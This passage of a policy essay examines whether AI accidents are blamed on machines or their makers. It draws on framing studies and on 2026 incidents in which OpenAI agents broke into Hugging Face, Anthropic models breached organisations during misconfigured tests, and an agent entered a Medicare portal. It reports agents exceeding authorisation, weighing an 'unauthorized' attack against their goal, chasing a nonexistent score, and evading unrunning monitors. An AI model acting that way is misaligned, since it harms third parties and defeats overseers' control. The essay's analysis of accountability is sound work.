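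Each side also has to know what the other believes. Two developers who privately put *p* at 20 percent may both build if each thinks the other dismisses the risk. Public warnings don't solve this, because a developer gains if its rival slows down, whether or not the warning is sincere. The Global Times's reply shows how a warning can be received when it comes from a competitor that also demands tighter chip controls.

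The New Indian Express's columnist describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which, for some combinations of lead, prize and danger, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. According to the columnist, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when its supply of chips falls. He complains that Amodei's September essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence about sharing incident data with Beijing.

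## Naming the machine or its maker as the cause

Officials who want to slow the AI race have to give orders to companies, and they are more likely to do so if the public sees companies as the source of the danger. But many reports of AI accidents name the machine as the cause. They describe an agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, for instance by running programs and visiting websites, as something that "goes rogue" or "attacks". Critics say this wording hides the people who built the agent and set it to work. In 2026, systems from two leading developers broke into other organisations' computers, and everyone who described the events had to decide whether to name the systems or the people behind them as the cause.

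### The people left out of the sentence

Johnson and Verdicchio (2017), in *Reframing AI Discourse*, attributed part of the confusion to the word "autonomous". Computer scientists call a program autonomous when it selects its actions as it runs, based on incoming data and without human input, as a robot vacuum cleaner does when it turns away from a chair. People outside the field take the word to mean something closer to human autonomy and picture a machine with its own interests.

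They used the term "sociotechnical blindness" for the habit of forgetting the people who decide what research to fund, which goals to program and where to deploy the system. They found it in a story by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro about a chess robot that kills the person trying to unplug it, because nothing in its goal counts against murder. They replied that a chess robot could do that only if somebody had given it the sensors and limbs it needed to kill. They made the same complaint about Yampolskiy, who had imagined that a machine told to make everyone happy might resort to lobotomies.

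Johnson and Verdicchio also attacked the philosopher Andreas Matthias's idea of a "responsibility gap". Matthias described a robot dog that learns to gallop because galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a child. He thought nobody could have foreseen this, so nobody could justly be held responsible. Johnson and Verdicchio replied that the designers had given the dog both the goal of saving power and the ability to gallop, and should have added the goal of avoiding obstacles. In their view, releasing a robot that can hurt people is a human act, and the people who do it are responsible for the consequences.

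This case rests partly on the claim that designers control what their machines can do, which is weaker now than it was in 2017. Johnson and Verdicchio pointed out that year that Microsoft's Twitter bot had learned racial slurs from other users but had not learned to get into internet banking. An agent that can write and run its own programs is much less limited. Anyone who thinks alignment is unsolvable would also deny that designers have this kind of control. But the claim that releasing a dangerous machine is a human act doesn't depend on designers having that control, and campaigners for a ban rely on much the same claim.

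Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) applies the complaint to legislation. A law that speaks of an AI system "making a decision" can blur the difference between producing an output and choosing to act on it, which only a person or an institution does. The essay recommends keeping "decide" for people and institutions and using verbs such as "classify" and "rank" for systems. Legislators would specify which contractor runs which face-matching program, and at what thresholds, instead of writing that AI verifies identity. The essay argues that wording matters but doesn't measure how much.

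### Whether the wording moves the blame

Minjoo Joo tested something close to the critics' claim in *It's the AI's Fault, Not Mine* (2024). Participants read about real cases in which an AI system had done something offensive, such as attaching racist labels to photographs, and then said how much they blamed the system, its programmer, the company and the government. In one experiment, Joo gave some participants a version in which the AI had a name, an age, a height and a hobby.

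People who thought the AI had a more humanlike mind blamed it considerably more. When Joo asked them to divide the blame among the parties, they gave the company less, but when they rated each party separately, they blamed the company just as much. The critics tend to treat blame as a fixed sum. It is one when a judge divides fault in percentages, as Barbier did after Deepwater Horizon, but a judge can't assign a percentage to software, and newspaper readers don't have to divide blame at all.

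Yochanan Bigman and colleagues found a clearer drop in blame in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2022). In their experiments, people were less outraged by sex discrimination in hiring when an algorithm did it than when a person did. They were also less inclined to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable, mainly because they didn't think an algorithm could be prejudiced. In Stone's terms, the story no longer had a villain with a motive. But the experiments compared a machine with an employee, so they don't show whether describing the same machine differently would change how much people blame the company.

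Describing a machine as an agent can even move responsibility towards the people who developed it. After Christie's sold an AI-generated portrait for $432,000, Ziv Epstein and colleagues (2020) described the software to some people as a tool and to others as an agent. Readers of the "agent" version gave less credit to the artist who had used the software and more to the people behind the technology. Nor do humanlike descriptions reliably raise trust, another of the critics' worries. Nanna Inie and colleagues (2024) randomly gave 954 people humanlike or plain descriptions of two invented AI products and found no overall difference in trust.

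Machines that act on vague goals may be useful to companies, whatever the public thinks of such machines. Nils Köbis and colleagues ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 people for *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025). Participants earned money according to the die rolls they reported. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they delegated the reporting to a machine and set its goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, without having to tell it to lie, between 12 and 16 percent stayed honest. This is a small game, but it suggests that people feel freer to cause a harm when they don't have to order it.

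Blame can also fall on someone other than the machine or its maker. Madeleine Elish calls the person nearest to an automated system its "moral crumple zone", because that person absorbs the blame as a car's bumper absorbs a crash. After the 2018 Uber crash, prosecutors found the company not criminally liable, although its engineers had turned off the emergency brake, but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The 2026 breaches had no equivalent of a safety driver, so the developers were the nearest humans.

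### Hugging Face and the four boxes

OpenAI's first account of the July attack did not name who or what caused it. Its July 21 notice called the attack a "security incident during model evaluation" (OpenAI, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), the company had said that the models acted without malicious intent and only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". A Hugging Face employee agreed that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This is useful evidence about the software, but we learn little from it about the company.

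On August 26, OpenAI was much franker in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It reported facts that fit each of Stone's four types, though sometimes loosely.

| Type of cause | What OpenAI reported | What people would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental | The agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed" | Nothing, apart from helping those affected |
| Mechanical | Training had reinforced earlier, similar kinds of cheating | How developers reward systems |
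| Inadvertent | Staff had seen warning signs in late May, and the company's monitors were not running on these tests | Supervision, and who hears about warnings |
| Intentional | The company ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have | Whether to run such tests at all |

The evidence for carelessness is the strongest. OpenAI estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Some staff knew by late May that an agent had reached the internet against the rules, but the leaders who handled a related alert on July 5 did not clearly see why the agents' messages to each other mattered.

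The evidence of intent is weak. OpenAI deliberately reduced the safeguards to find out what the models could do, but nothing in its account suggests that anyone expected an attack on another company. A prosecutor could at most argue recklessness.

Coverage of the Hugging Face breach differed in how it assigned responsibility to the AI agents and to OpenAI. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, described agents that had escaped the company's control. The Washington Examiner also made the agents the subject of its headline, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses instead on the company, which "missed and failed to act on" those signs. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* describes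 both an agent that "acted unprompted" and a list of things that went wrong at OpenAI. The security advisory firm IANS titled its article *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), which shifts the focus from the attack to how staff handled warnings.

The critics are right that "agents attacked Hugging Face" is inadequate on its own. But saying only that OpenAI supervised its tests badly leaves out that nobody had asked the agents to leave the test or work together. In one passage of the reasoning that OpenAI published, a model called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and then weighed it against the goal. Other agents declined to take part. Those that carried on were partly after a higher score that didn't exist, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check what they thought it did.

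The recommended plain verbs would describe this event poorly. "OpenAI ran a program that accessed another company's servers" is accurate, but it leaves out why the event alarmed people. It would also imply that better security is enough, although OpenAI itself listed several kinds of misaligned behaviour among the causes.

People can admit that a thing acted without orders and still hold its owner responsible. For example, the owner of a dangerous animal may have to pay for a bite no matter how careful he was.

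### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic reviewed its records after the Hugging Face attack and disclosed breaches on July 30. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), three of Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

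Calling the tests "misconfigured" implies a human cause, since somebody configured them, but doesn't identify who. It also makes the problem sound like one an engineer could fix in an afternoon. In Stone's scheme, this is an inadvertent cause that contains a mechanical one. If a test leaves real computers within reach, a model can harm them while doing roughly what the testers asked, like a punch press that closes on a hand.

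A developer has reason to prefer this word to "rogue", because a fault in a setting does not call into question the system's goals or the company's ability to align them. The explanation would no longer be enough if the records, which the company holds, showed that a model had recognised a real target and carried on.

This makes AI accidents harder to investigate than a dam failure. The Buffalo Creek commissioners could inspect what was left of the dam, but AI developers usually supply the evidence for whatever causal story they tell. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that in October Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told an Australian parliamentary committee that the company had searched hundreds of millions of records and found no similar cases on Australian sites. The committee had no independent way to check this.

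### The Medicare portal

Australia was investigating a breach by an OpenAI agent. In June the agent, assigned to research medical spending, got into an old statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. It retrieved aggregate figures and internal files that weren't public. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. The company discovered the breach in August, while reviewing old training runs, and told Services Australia on September 10.

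OpenAI first described the event in an email to an address for tip-offs from the public. The government later tabled the email in parliament, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes it. OpenAI wrote about a "security vulnerability" and said that one of its models had "identified a way to make the server carry out instructions". The model is the subject of that sentence, and the agency's server is what needs repair. The email reads like a tip from a helpful outsider, although OpenAI's model had already been inside the server.

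Staff at Services Australia found the email about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

OpenAI had changed its tone by October 6, when its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before the committee in Sydney. He began by apologizing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), and said the company's response had not been good enough. He said it had wanted to understand the facts before telling anyone. He described the break-in as accidental and "not super sophisticated". So he was readier to admit carelessness in how OpenAI handled the three months after the breach than in the breach itself.

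Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes Kwon as saying that agents "can be used in an accidental way, which is what happened here". The word "used" implies that someone was using them. He also advised Australian organisations to spend more on protecting their websites, which left part of the cause with the victim. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the breach "utterly unacceptable". Kwon agreed that nobody might have discovered it if OpenAI hadn't sent the email.

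### The story officials adopted

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese blamed the machine but directed his policy at the company. In a November 10 statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), he said that "a rogue AI agent" had "infiltrated government websites" and called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. That day he accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by government agencies. They cover compulsory incident reporting and possible changes to the criminal law.

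This fits Joo's result for people who rated each party separately. Albanese could blame the agent without letting the company off.

Ministers also proposed a regulator for AI safety. According to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*, companies that train the most advanced systems would have to let outsiders evaluate their models, quickly disclose rogue behaviour and maintain security at every stage of development, or face large penalties. The government also treated its own systems as part of the problem, and ordered a search of them for weaknesses that agents could exploit, to finish by March.

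None of this will punish OpenAI. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news aggregator's copy of a press report, describes a breach that broke no current law. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and Albanese called the hack minor. Speaking about future breaches, the home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "did not know the computer was loaded". His comparison with a gun treats the rogue agent as a weapon that somebody left lying about.

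One option under study is a crime of "failure to prevent". Australia has had such an offence for foreign bribery since 2024. If an employee or agent bribes a foreign official for a company's benefit, the company is guilty unless it had adequate procedures to prevent the bribery, and prosecutors don't have to show that its directors knew. A similar law for AI would hold a company responsible for a rogue system as it is already responsible for an employee who pays bribes. In Stone's terms, the harm would count as neglect rather than accident unless the company proved otherwise.

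By December the government still had no AI law and planned to introduce one in 2027. It has not published the review's findings, so outsiders can see which remedies officials chose but not exactly which cause they identified. The remedies suggest that officials blamed carelessness. They resemble the permits and inspections that followed Buffalo Creek, and they assume that a careful company can run powerful agents safely. Campaigners for a ban have won the argument in Canberra that humans cause AI accidents, but blaming carelessness doesn't help their case much. Richard Marles, the defence minister, said that AI is "not a technology we can run away from".

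### What a defendant can no longer say in California

California had already barred one version of the accident story from civil cases. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The final Assembly vote was 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and the law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

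Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with the defence that the legislators barred, according to the committee's *AB 316* (2025). Their example of an attempt was a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot had promised a man a discount on a flight to his grandmother's funeral. The airline refused to give him the discount, calling the chatbot a "separate legal entity". A tribunal in British Columbia made the airline pay $812.02 and said it should have been obvious that a company is responsible for its own website.

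The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) describes AI systems as "tools used by human beings". That is Johnson and Verdicchio's position turned into law. But the committee's staff also expected cases in which a system would do something that its owner didn't want and that no one could trace to a design choice. Negligence law has trouble with such cases, because a person is negligent only if they create an unreasonable risk of foreseeable harm.

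Two opponents of the bill, the industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would read it as a ban on any evidence about how the AI had behaved. The final text meets that objection by letting defendants present evidence about causation, whether anyone could have foreseen the harm, and the fault of other people or companies.

So the accident story survives in a weaker form. A company can't blame the machine, but it can still argue that no sensible developer would have expected a machine to do what it did. In the invented blackout described earlier, the spokesman would have to stop saying that the system ran amok, but the company's lawyers could still say that no expert had described such a failure. Their defense would have moved from Stone's accidental category to the inadvertent one, where the dispute is about how careful the company was. A plaintiff would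 still have to prove the other parts of the case.

The law applies only once someone has been harmed and has sued, so it doesn't stop anyone from building anything.

### "Unsolvable" before and after the harm

A company's defense that it could not have foreseen a harm depends on what its people said earlier. Suppose a system causes a disaster and its developer pleads that nobody could have controlled it. If the developer reaches this conclusion only afterwards, the plea works much like Pittston's "act of God" claim, explaining why the harm happened and why no precaution would have helped. But if the developer's staff wrote before the launch that nobody could control such a system, their statement shows that they expected to lose control and went ahead.

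The plaintiff would then have little reason to argue that the company tested too little or monitored too late, and would instead attack the decision to build the system, as campaigners for a ban do.

OpenAI has made it harder for itself to claim surprise. Its staff wrote in 2023 that existing alignment methods would not work on superintelligence, and in August 2026 it called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". But it doesn't describe the problem as unsolvable. It found that the safeguards ordinary customers get could cut its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold.

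Whether a hundredfold improvement is enough depends on what counts as "solved." OpenAI searched billions of agent runs to find its past incidents. If one run in a million went wrong, a billion runs would produce a thousand incidents. An engineer might accept that rate for agents that can copy some health statistics, and try to lower it further. The improvement would not be enough by Yampolskiy's standard, which allows a superintelligence no mistakes at all.

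The Australian proposal would raise the same question. If the new offence follows the bribery law, a company will escape conviction by showing that it had adequate procedures. If a court believed that no procedure can contain a certain kind of system, it could decide that none was adequate, and no company could then run such a system in Australia without risking conviction. The offence would amount to a ban, but only for companies that expected to still exist at the time of the trial. Or the court could decide that a company had done enough if it did everything its competitors do, in which case the claim that alignment is unsolvable would be a complete defence.

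A rule that punishes companies for what they knew also gives them a reason not to find out. Tobacco lawyers learned to be careful about what scientists put in writing, and an AI company's lawyers could give the same advice about any finding that a system can't be controlled. Australia's government seems to have considered this, since companies that report incidents in time can expect some protection from penalties, which would make it less risky for them to look. But the developers with the best evidence of danger would then face the lightest punishment for it, unless they lose that protection if they build the next system despite the evidence.
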